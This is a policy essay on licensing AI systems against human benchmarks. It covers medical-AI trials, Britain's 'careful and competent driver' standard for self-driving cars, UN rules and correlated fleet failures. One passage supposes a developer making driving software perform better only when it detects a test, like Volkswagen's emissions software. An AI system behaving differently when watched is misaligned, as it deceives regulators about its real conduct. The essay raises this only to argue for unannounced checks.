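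Exam scores didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked out the MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on them while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. Tests with an AI system playing the patient didn't predict the results either. The simulated patients did better than real people, and how often they identified conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

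The participants were acting, and the models date from 2024, so the trial can't settle how people would do with a current chatbot. Exam-style testing can also make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on the same medical situations, presented both in an exam format and as ordinary patient messages. The models did 6.4 points better with the ordinary messages. But the researchers wrote those messages themselves, whereas the Oxford volunteers' main difficulty was knowing what to write.

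Users with medical training seem to benefit more from a model's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. The students worked from written cases, so someone else had already gathered and organised the relevant information.

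An AI system can also learn to interview patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE on 100 patients with upcoming urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to ask about symptoms, look for gaps in its information and check its understanding with the patient before suggesting anything. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's treatment plans more practical and better value.

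This is much more encouraging than the Oxford trial, though the conditions were easier. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Staff could also read AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before seeing the patient, so their own diagnoses were not an independent comparison.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial that measured what happened to patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. For about half of them, a model that Michigan Public (2026) identifies as GPT-4o checked the clinician's notes in the background. An earlier study at the same company's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with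 the tool. In the new trial, experts again judged the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of the assisted clinicians' patients and 2.0 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92 per cent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in fewer than a fifth of cases. A model can give a trained professional the right answer without changing what happens to the patient.

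### Driving tests for vehicles

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued in 2015 that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a licensing test. According to *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015), they expected performance to vary between manufacturers, much as it does between people. But they rejected graduated licensing, which lets new drivers practise in easier conditions before they face harder ones. A teenager who drives for a year in daylight becomes better prepared to drive at night, but they argued that a vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or lacks them, and experience in other conditions won't supply what is missing. They made an exception for manufacturers that choose to limit their vehicles. A car that can't handle snow could have a provisional licence that excludes driving in snow, then take an unrestricted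 test after an upgrade.

The argument still holds up fairly well. Developers can now use recordings from one city to train software for another, so some experience carries over, but it goes to the next version, which is in effect a new candidate. California's required test miles therefore mainly give the developer and the regulator evidence about an existing system, whereas a teenager's 50 hours of practice are meant to improve the driver.

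Henry Liu, who leads the same university's testing centre for autonomous vehicles, has proposed a national driving test for them. The test would check whether a vehicle can turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian, according to Krisher (2024) in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*. Liu accepts that no test could prevent every crash. The aim is to keep poor performers off the road, and a company ready to deploy on a large scale should find the test easy.

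Passing the human driving test is a sensible minimum for a self-driving vehicle, but examiners would have to vary the test. A person who can turn left at one junction can do it at most others, whereas a developer could tune a vehicle to pass at a known test site. The test would need unfamiliar junctions, different pedestrians and bad weather, with some scenarios kept secret.

Britain's driving test agency has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to apply its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles, according to a June 2026 Department for Transport consultation on safety principles. Officials will first use the framework to assess applications for commercial pilots, and the department expects it to support full authorisation later. The draft principles cover familiar parts of a driving test, such as vehicle control, response to hazards, and behaviour towards other road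 users. They also require a vehicle to recognise the limits of its design and have a strategy for when it may exceed them.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Pilot schemes in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are on the road. The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers in simulations, on test tracks and on the road, they will be as safe as those drivers. A human driving test relies on the same inference, but it is less secure for an automated vehicle, which could do everything an examiner thinks to check and still mishandle something that no human driver would find difficult. The Act requires the government to assess the fleet's performance every year, which should reveal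 such failures, but only after some have happened.

### What an exam can rule out

Failing an exam is more informative than passing it. A system that doesn't know which drugs are dangerous together shouldn't advise patients, however well it interviews them. But in medicine, human pass marks are now too low to screen out systems that lack essential knowledge. All 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested beat the MedQA pass mark, including Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model small enough to run on a laptop. On a harder set of exam-style questions without answer options, Llama 3.1 8B got only about 23 per cent right.

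An exam for AI should therefore use unpublished questions, require written answers, and include cases where the right response is to ask for more information or refer the patient. It should draw heavily on the kinds of question that models get wrong, even if students find them easy. Even such an exam can't show what happens when a worried person types half of their symptoms into a phone. Bean and colleagues want developers to test systems with real users before release, which the Oxford Internet Institute compares to requiring clinical trials for new medicines. A system that will treat people also needs a period of supervised work like AMIE's, and then a comparison of patients' outcomes like the one in Kenya.

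These later stages are slow and expensive, which is a good reason to keep the exam. GPT-5.6 Luna answered all 3,076 questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's multiple-choice test for less than nine dollars, while the Kenyan trial needed 103 clinicians and nearly 10,000 patients. Some proposals for licensing medical AI include a minimum exam score, which could cheaply screen out weak systems before anyone tries them on patients.

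## Which human sets the standard

Before a regulator can require an AI system to be as good as a human, it has to choose which human. The benchmark could be the weakest person who still gets a licence, the average practitioner, a careful and competent one, an expert, or the best alternative available, such as a skilled person with good equipment. The choice can decide whether a system passes. For example, a model that scored 75 per cent on MedQA would beat the pass mark of about 60 but fall short of the human experts' 87. Proposals for medical AI add further benchmarks, including the median exam score and the "reasonably prudent" practitioner, but regulators have argued longest about the benchmark for driving.

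### One system against several benchmarks

The average can be a misleading benchmark for driving, because a few dangerous drivers can cause a large share of the crashes. The example below uses invented figures for a town with 1,000 drivers who each drive 10,000 miles a year.

| Type of driver | Number | Crashes per million miles | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired or reckless | 50 | 50 | 25 |
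| Weak, like someone who only just passed the test | 200 | 8 | 16 |
| Careful and competent | 650 | 2 | 13 |
| Expert | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 5.5 | 55 |

Suppose a self-driving system has four crashes per million miles. That is half the weak driver's rate and 27 per cent below the average, but twice the careful driver's rate and four times the expert's. The system would compare even less well if the best available alternative were an expert in a car that brakes automatically in an emergency.

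Three-quarters of the town's drivers are safer than this system. It beats the average only because 50 people cause nearly half of the crashes. Without them, the average crash rate falls from 5.5 to about 3.2, which is lower than the system's.

Whether the town becomes safer depends on whose driving the system replaces. If it did all the driving, crashes would fall from 55 a year to 40. If only the 50 impaired or reckless drivers switched to it, they would fall to 32. But if only the careful and competent drivers switched, crashes would rise to 68. A regulator usually can't know in advance who will switch, which is a good argument for using the careful driver as the benchmark. A system with that driver's crash rate would make this town less safe only if experts switched to it and hardly any weak or reckless drivers did, and even then it would add at most one crash a year.

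### Britain's three options

In a consultation that opened in December 2020, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked the public and the industry about three safety benchmarks for self-driving vehicles. The vehicles could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Of the 89 replies, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver who is never at fault. The other 38 suggested variations or something else. Everyone agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer.

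Several developers warned that a high initial standard would keep useful vehicles off the road. Mobileye, which makes automated driving systems, thought beating the average driver was a realistic goal. It estimated that the average driver has one accident every 50,000 hours, though it called this a "back of the envelope" calculation and based it on American statistics. The commissions wanted a comparison with British drivers, since road deaths in some American states and European Union countries are more than four times as high as in Britain. A system could beat the average driver in one of those places and still be much more dangerous than the average British driver.

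Other respondents wanted a fixed improvement on human driving. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested starting at 5 per cent and adding another 5 per cent every two years, while the Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75 per cent fewer casualties per kilometre on the same kinds of road. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, proposed using a competent driver in a car with the most advanced driver assistance on sale as the standard. That standard is a version of the best available alternative and would rise as ordinary cars improved. Transport for London thought all three of the commissions' options were too low.

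The commissions also suggested comparing the vehicles only with people who may legally drive. Statisticians would leave out deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. In the invented town, removing the 50 impaired or reckless drivers has much the same effect.

A single crash rate can also hide who gets hurt. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured, compared with 575 people in cars. A vehicle that protected its passengers well could reduce total casualties while making the roads more dangerous for cyclists. The commissions expected the published standard to guard against this.

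They left the choice of benchmark to ministers because they saw deciding which risks the public should accept as a political judgement. But they thought the minimum should be fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers cause, and they insisted that the standard "needs to be measurable".

### A careful driver without a number

The government of the day proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56 per cent of respondents supported the proposal and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could drive that well or that the standard would reduce collisions.

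Parliament then wrote the benchmark into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The second aim matters because, as the invented town shows, comparing two kinds of driver doesn't show what will happen to the total.

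The Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation contains the draft statement. It sets the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, which is the lowest level compatible with the Act. Under its ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
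5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the territory where it will operate.

An examiner could watch for most of these on a test drive. But no single vehicle can demonstrate on a test route that it improves road safety for all, because that improvement results from many journeys. The draft explains that this principle includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, which answers the worry about cyclists.

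The principle about territory comes closest to defining the careful driver. Under it, any data a developer uses about human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This is stricter than the commissions' idea of counting only people who may legally drive, because it also excludes a sober, licensed driver who is looking at a phone. It is also harder to apply. A breath test can show that someone was drunk, but after a crash there may be no record of where the driver was looking.

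The department gave several reasons for not setting a standard above "careful and competent". Nobody has defined one, and when the department asked for examples, many of the suggested behaviours were ones people had also listed for a careful driver. A higher British standard would add requirements beyond the international ones and, by slowing authorisation, delay the expected safety benefits. The department also cited Waymo's crash record in the United States as evidence that existing systems can do better than the average driver.

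The argument from international rules is practical and has some merit for a country that wants foreign manufacturers to sell there. The argument from definition is weaker, because the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The department could easily define a higher standard as a percentage improvement, but it rejected numerical targets too.

It objects to a numerical standard partly because the British pilots are small and crash figures take time to arrive. It also identifies problems with the figures for human drivers. Crash rates vary between types of road, there may be too little data for a particular locality, and official statistics omit some collisions. Past problems with data from some police forces make local comparisons even less reliable.

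These are good reasons not to require a crash target before the first vehicles go into service, but they don't remove the need for one later. The transport secretary must report each year on how far the vehicles are meeting the Act's two aims, including whether they are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The draft doesn't give a crash rate for those drivers, so officials will eventually have to estimate one or find another way to make the comparison.

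The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The minister, Lightwood (2026), had told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the next step would depend on the consultation's outcome. The government doesn't appear to have published a final statement by early December.

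### How the public pictures a careful driver

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and villages around Acle in Norfolk. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in each area. Participants discussed road safety, questioned an expert and worked through examples of road incidents.

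Before the workshops, 38 per cent of those surveyed considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles, and 45 per cent weren't sure. Afterwards, 73 per cent considered it reasonable. Much of this change seems to have come from the facilitators' explanation. Many people had taken the phrase to mean something more ordinary, and support grew once they understood from a graph that it meant a driver well above the average. The sample wasn't representative of the country, and a shorter explanation in a leaflet might persuade far fewer people.

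Participants also disagreed about how many people already drive this well. Most of the drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. In Stirling, some non-drivers wanted the benchmark to match the best 5 per cent of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers would meet it. If a regulator uses the phrase "careful and competent" without further detail, people will therefore expect different standards.

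When participants considered road incidents, they rarely accepted that the circumstances excused the driver, and tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. The researchers note that participants had already learned that the benchmark was high, which may have made them stricter. The assumption is still a problem for the government, because if a careful driver never crashes, every crash involving a self-driving vehicle looks like a breach of the standard, even when the fleet as a whole meets it. The careful and competent drivers in the invented town still have 13 crashes a year, and the department thinks it would be unrealistic to expect self-driving vehicles to have none.

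Some participants were more forgiving. Non-drivers in Leicester pointed out that people give human drivers some leniency, since it would be unfair to ban everyone who has one accident, and suggested that automated cars should get the same chance. Others rejected the human comparison altogether, including one rural non-driver who wanted a higher benchmark that wasn't based on "humans and what humans do".

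People mostly described careful driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, leaving enough space and choosing a suitable speed for the conditions. They seldom mentioned casualty statistics unprompted. When asked for a human example, one person proposed the standard of an advanced driving test, and a driving instructor with 22 years' experience proposed an experienced instructor. Both examples are closer to an expert than to an ordinary careful driver.

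The department's decision to write its principles as behaviours fits these discussions well. But when 84 people were surveyed afterwards about which evidence they would trust most, only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver, while 16 chose real-world safety results and 35 chose independent certification or audits. Most participants had come to accept the benchmark, but they also wanted someone other than the manufacturer to check whether a vehicle met it.

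### The same driver in the UN rules

The UN forum that approved rules for automated driving in June 2026 used the same benchmark. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), a central principle of the forum's global technical regulation is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The forum also approved Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. The global regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

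Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News suggested in June when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. Britain plans to check vehicles against the regulation during type approval and then against its own principles at the authorisation stage, so a self-driving car would be assessed against the careful-driver standard twice.

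Unlike a driving test, the two UN texts rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group gave this explanation at a meeting reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the global text, calls the safety case that text's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must support its case with simulations, track tests and road tests, and the authorities may ask for audits, demonstrations or more testing.

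This leaves open how a manufacturer should show that its system matches a careful driver. Britain proposed an answer on 31 May, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Each manufacturer would explain how it had interpreted and applied the benchmark, taking account of national differences. It could compare the system with a reference driver or assess the system's behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document: Competent and careful driver* summarises a revised proposal under which no approach would be presumed better than another and a manufacturer could combine several.

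The guidance for UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, uses a reference driver to model how a careful human responds when another car cuts in. This imaginary driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. Engineers can simulate thousands of such situations, work out which crashes the imaginary driver would avoid, and expect the system to avoid them too. This sets a precise standard for sudden braking, but it is a much weaker test of whether the system would have noticed the other driver's impatience and left a larger gap beforehand, which is what the workshop participants meant by careful.

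Under the proposed guidance, two manufacturers could win approval by comparing their systems with different careful drivers, and other countries would ordinarily have to recognise both approvals. The strictness of the standard would then depend largely on whether the approving authority was willing to reject an undemanding comparison. The drafting group is still working on the question, and its agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes assessments based on the competent and careful driver.

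The British consultation describes a more concrete benchmark from the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, which is considering how to assess automated lane-keeping systems. The RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners at the CBR, the organisation that runs Dutch driving tests. Assessors would compare a system's behaviour with several human driving standards.

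This benchmark is useful because it refers to real people, since the CBR has to decide whom it admits. Assessors could, for example, have successful applicants drive the same routes as an automated car and score both. The RDW's driver is more skilled than most licence holders, though not yet a trained examiner. If Britain used the same definition, its standard would probably be higher than many people expect from the words "careful and competent".

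### Compared with a learner driver

Formally, Britain requires no more of self-driving vehicles than of a new driver. Its criminal law defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and makes no exception for new drivers. The earlier government proposal also called for vehicles to meet the standard of behaviour "expected of human drivers".

The entry requirement is stricter for a self-driving vehicle than for a human driver, even though the rule for behaviour on the road is nearly the same. A British learner can make up to 15 minor faults in a practical test of about 40 minutes and still pass, as long as they make no serious or dangerous ones. After that, the law assumes the new driver is careful until there is evidence to the contrary. A manufacturer has to produce evidence before the vehicle goes on the road, and that evidence has to cover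 all the conditions in which the vehicle will drive itself.

Some alternatives would widen the gap. Cycling UK told the law commissions that an automated vehicle should never drive in a way that would lose a human candidate points in a driving test. That would rule out even the 15 minor faults a learner may make in a test, and it would apply to every journey. A requirement to beat the average driver could be much easier to meet. In the invented town, a system could meet it while crashing nearly three times as often as a careful driver.

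The same test can also reveal more about a machine than about a person. Someone who usually speeds can slow down for 40 minutes while an examiner is in the car. Software ordinarily drives the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so its driving during a test shows how it usually drives. But a dishonest developer could try to make software drive better only during tests, much as Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Unannounced checks on ordinary journeys would make that harder.

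A vehicle's own sensors can measure much of the behaviour described in Britain's draft principles, such as its speed, its distance from a cyclist, how often it brakes sharply and how soon it responds to a hazard. Consideration and common sense are harder to judge, but driving examiners make similar judgements every day. The department could ask several examiners to score the same recorded journeys without telling them whether a person or a computer was driving. If they gave very different scores to the same journey, the criteria would need more detail. The scores of people whom examiners consider careful could then set a pass mark, which the draft principles lack.

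The principles can also conflict. Rural non-drivers in the workshops wanted automated vehicles to follow the Highway Code exactly. Rural drivers expected them to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and some worried that rigid obedience would frustrate other motorists into driving dangerously. A scoring system that only counted broken rules would penalise some things careful drivers do, so assessors would need to agree on how to score such cases before testing any vehicle.

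A reliable score could still measure the wrong things. The workshop researchers recommended that the government define outcome measures as well as behaviours. Once enough vehicles are in service, officials could check whether the best-scoring models have fewer injury crashes on similar roads. If they don't, the test needs to change, even if those models drive like a careful human.

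## Reasons for asking more of machines than of people

The reasons people give for stricter requirements on machines don't all support the same rule. Some would justify a higher pass mark, so that a machine has to perform better than a person, for example by crashing less often. Others justify only different checks for problems that a human licensing test can safely ignore.

### Copies that fail together

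Copies of one system share its faults, so they tend to fail at the same time. A thousand failures on one day can do more harm than a thousand spread over several months. A regulator who looks only at how often a system fails will therefore underestimate the danger of running many copies of it.

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Imagine a city with n = 1,000 taxis, each with a probability p = 0.01 of stalling in the road on any given day. The average is np, or ten stalled taxis a day, whether people or software drive them. The variance measures how widely the daily number swings around that average:

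np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two taxis. It is 0 if the taxis stall independently, which is roughly the case with human drivers. It is 1 if they all stall together, as copies of one system might when they meet the same problem. The variance is np(1 − p) when ρ is 0 and n²p(1 − p), a thousand times larger, when ρ is 1. The table below gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

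| Correlation between taxis | Average stalled per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

In the independent fleet, more than 20 taxis stall on about one day every two years. In the perfectly correlated fleet, all 1,000 stall on one day in 100, and none stall on the other days. If the city can tow 20 taxis a day, it can nearly always clear the independent fleet's stalled taxis, but three or four times a year the correlated fleet leaves 980 in the road. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, though even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation of the number that stall each day.

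Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the same relationship to the average of many agents' errors. If each of n agents' errors has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ². Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. The part that adding models cannot reduce was about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The link with capability is tentative because the study covered only seven models.

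Correlation can also help. In the same researchers' simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. But when every trader received the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error in a market of AI traders rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Using a different company's model gives only partial protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option substantially more often than the one-third expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's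 90.5, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

A second opinion is less useful when both advisers tend to make the same mistakes. If two lawyers each give bad advice to one client in ten and their errors are independent, only one client in a hundred gets bad advice from both. If their errors always coincide, one client in ten does. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often several models fail the same person, as well as each model's own error rate.

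On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock that followed mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. But the company's robotaxis added to the problem. They normally treat a dead light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation first. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but so many asked for confirmation at once that responses were delayed.

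People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation. San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's records can't give a comprehensive view, so the full effect may never be known. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first.

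An examiner who rode through a single dark junction in one of these cars would probably have passed it. The problem arose because many cars needed help at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

The best reply is that a repair also reaches every copy. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power outages (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). In the imaginary city, both fleets average 3,650 stalls a year. If engineers fix the correlated fleet's fault after its first bad day, that fault causes 1,000 stalls in total, while the human drivers continue to stall ten times a day. But the repair comes too late for anyone harmed on the first day, and a faulty update can reach every copy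 just as fast.

Other defences of shared algorithms come from research on hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many employers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one employer alone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the danger. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. That is a good answer about jobs, but it doesn't apply to medicine or driving, where the number of misdiagnosed patients or blocked ambulances isn't fixed. Their other point, that discrimination and similar faults may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, applies better to those fields.

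### Cheaper improvement

If society should demand more where improvement is easier, it should demand more of machines than of people. A developer can improve a system once and send the new version everywhere, whereas a person takes years to become a better doctor and the next trainee has to start again.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, mostly oppose stricter standards for algorithms, but they think a double standard would probably be justified if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Efficiency aside, they see little reason to adopt a system that is no better than a person. However, efficiency can matter a great deal. A patient who can't get an appointment would be much better off with a system as good as a doctor.

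The main objection is that a requirement above the human level can keep a worse performer in place. Suppose doctors make ten errors per 1,000 cases and a diagnostic system makes seven, but the regulator demands five, which the developer needs six months to reach. Refusing approval leads to three extra errors per 1,000 cases during those six months. Refusal could still result in fewer errors overall if an approved developer would have put off improving, because each month at seven errors instead of five adds two per 1,000 cases. But early approval would have to delay the improvement by more than nine months for that to happen.

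The regulator could instead approve the system at seven errors and require five by a fixed date. Zerilli and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, between compulsory software upgrades and professionals' mandatory continuing education. If the developer misses the deadline, withdrawing the system would hurt patients, because it still makes fewer errors than doctors. The developer knows this, so a fine or a ban on new customers would be a more believable threat than withdrawal.

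Testing a machine also costs less than testing a person, especially in simulation, so a regulator could reasonably want far more evidence about the machine even if the required error rate were the same for both.

### The applicant's own interest

Refusing people a licence can do them serious harm, because they need to earn a living and get around. This gives a licensing authority a reason to be lenient with people that doesn't apply to software.

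Licensing a person does more good than harm if the combined benefit to the applicant and everyone else is greater than the expected harm to everyone else. If software gains nothing from being licensed, the benefit to everyone else has to be greater than that harm by itself. So even if a teenager and a machine were equally dangerous and equally useful to others, it could be right to license only the teenager.

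A licence benefits the person who holds it, but how much extra risk to others that justifies depends on the work. A teenager in a village without buses may gain a great deal from driving, so a society might reasonably accept some extra risk on the road. Extra risk in an operating theatre is much harder to justify. Few patients would accept a less skilled surgeon because the surgeon needs the income, since the patient would bear the risk and get nothing in return.

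The usual reply is that patients, clients and passengers have interests too. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan note that self-driving cars would create opportunities for people who can't drive because of age or disability. A blind person gains from a driverless taxi much of what a teenager gains from a licence. That gain belongs in B, and a regulator who counts the teenager's mobility but ignores the blind passenger's values the same interest differently. The same goes for the help legal software could give someone facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer. The argument for asking more of machines therefore matters mainly where software would replace people without serving anyone new.

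The applicant's interest also matters after the licence is issued. A doctor accused of incompetence deserves a hearing before losing a livelihood, but a regulator can suspend software first and investigate afterwards without treating it unfairly, provided its users have an alternative.

### Risk to people who gain nothing

Taking a risk for your own benefit is different from imposing one on someone else. A robotaxi passenger accepts some risk in return for a journey, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't agreed to any and may not benefit. If a machine moves risk from passengers to cyclists, perhaps it should need a stronger justification than a good overall safety record.

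Consider a system that cuts total road deaths in a city of one million people. These figures are invented.

| Group | Deaths a year before | Deaths a year after |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 20 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The system would prevent 35 deaths among passengers and pedestrians, but five more cyclists would die, making cycling a third more dangerous. The city should welcome the system if it judges only by total deaths.

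Most cyclists also walk and travel by car, so they share in the gains. If everyone in the city does as much of each as everyone else, each person's annual risk of death from those activities falls by 35 in a million. If 200,000 people cycle, each one's cycling risk rises by 25 in a million, so even cyclists are safer overall. If only 100,000 cycle, it rises by 50 in a million, and their overall risk is 15 in a million higher. The same death toll can therefore make everyone safer, or make cyclists less safe while everyone else benefits, depending on how many people share the added cycling risk.

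One way to judge the harder case is contractualism, the theory that a rule is fair only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Hedden and Raghavan describe how the philosopher Kathleen Creel applies it to hiring algorithms. People shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. By the same reasoning, cyclists in the city have a strong complaint if the cars could prevent the extra deaths by leaving a wider gap when they overtake. Their complaint is much weaker if only keeping the system off the road would prevent those deaths, because the passengers and pedestrians who would die without it have a complaint too.

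A defender of the system can fairly add that this problem is not unique to machines. Cyclists never consented to human drivers either, and licensing authorities don't refuse drivers who buy heavier cars, which put others at more risk. But because one approval can cover a whole fleet, the regulator has a chance to consider who will bear the risk, which it never has with individual drivers.

Raising the overall pass mark wouldn't help the cyclists much. A manufacturer could cut total deaths from 70 to 55 by protecting passengers better, while 20 cyclists still died each year. Britain's draft safety principle on risk to particular groups deals with this more directly.

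### What the public demands

Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured this in three American studies, the first of which analysed answers from 1,745 people in a nationally representative sample. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. At the higher levels of safety, people were significantly less willing to ride with the machine than with an equally safe human.

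Respondents also thought highly of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more of self-driving cars.

Respondents to that question could not say they were worse than average, so a second study asked 896 people to rank themselves instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of American drivers, and people again set a higher standard for the machine.

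In the third study, in May 2018, researchers tried to correct the overconfidence. About half of the 1,925 participants, who came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, first read that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. Their ranking of their own driving fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overall, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent.

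All three studies measured what people said about hypothetical rides, when very few had been in a driverless taxi. They also measured willingness to ride rather than opinions about what the law should allow, and someone who refuses to get into a car may not want to ban it for everyone else.

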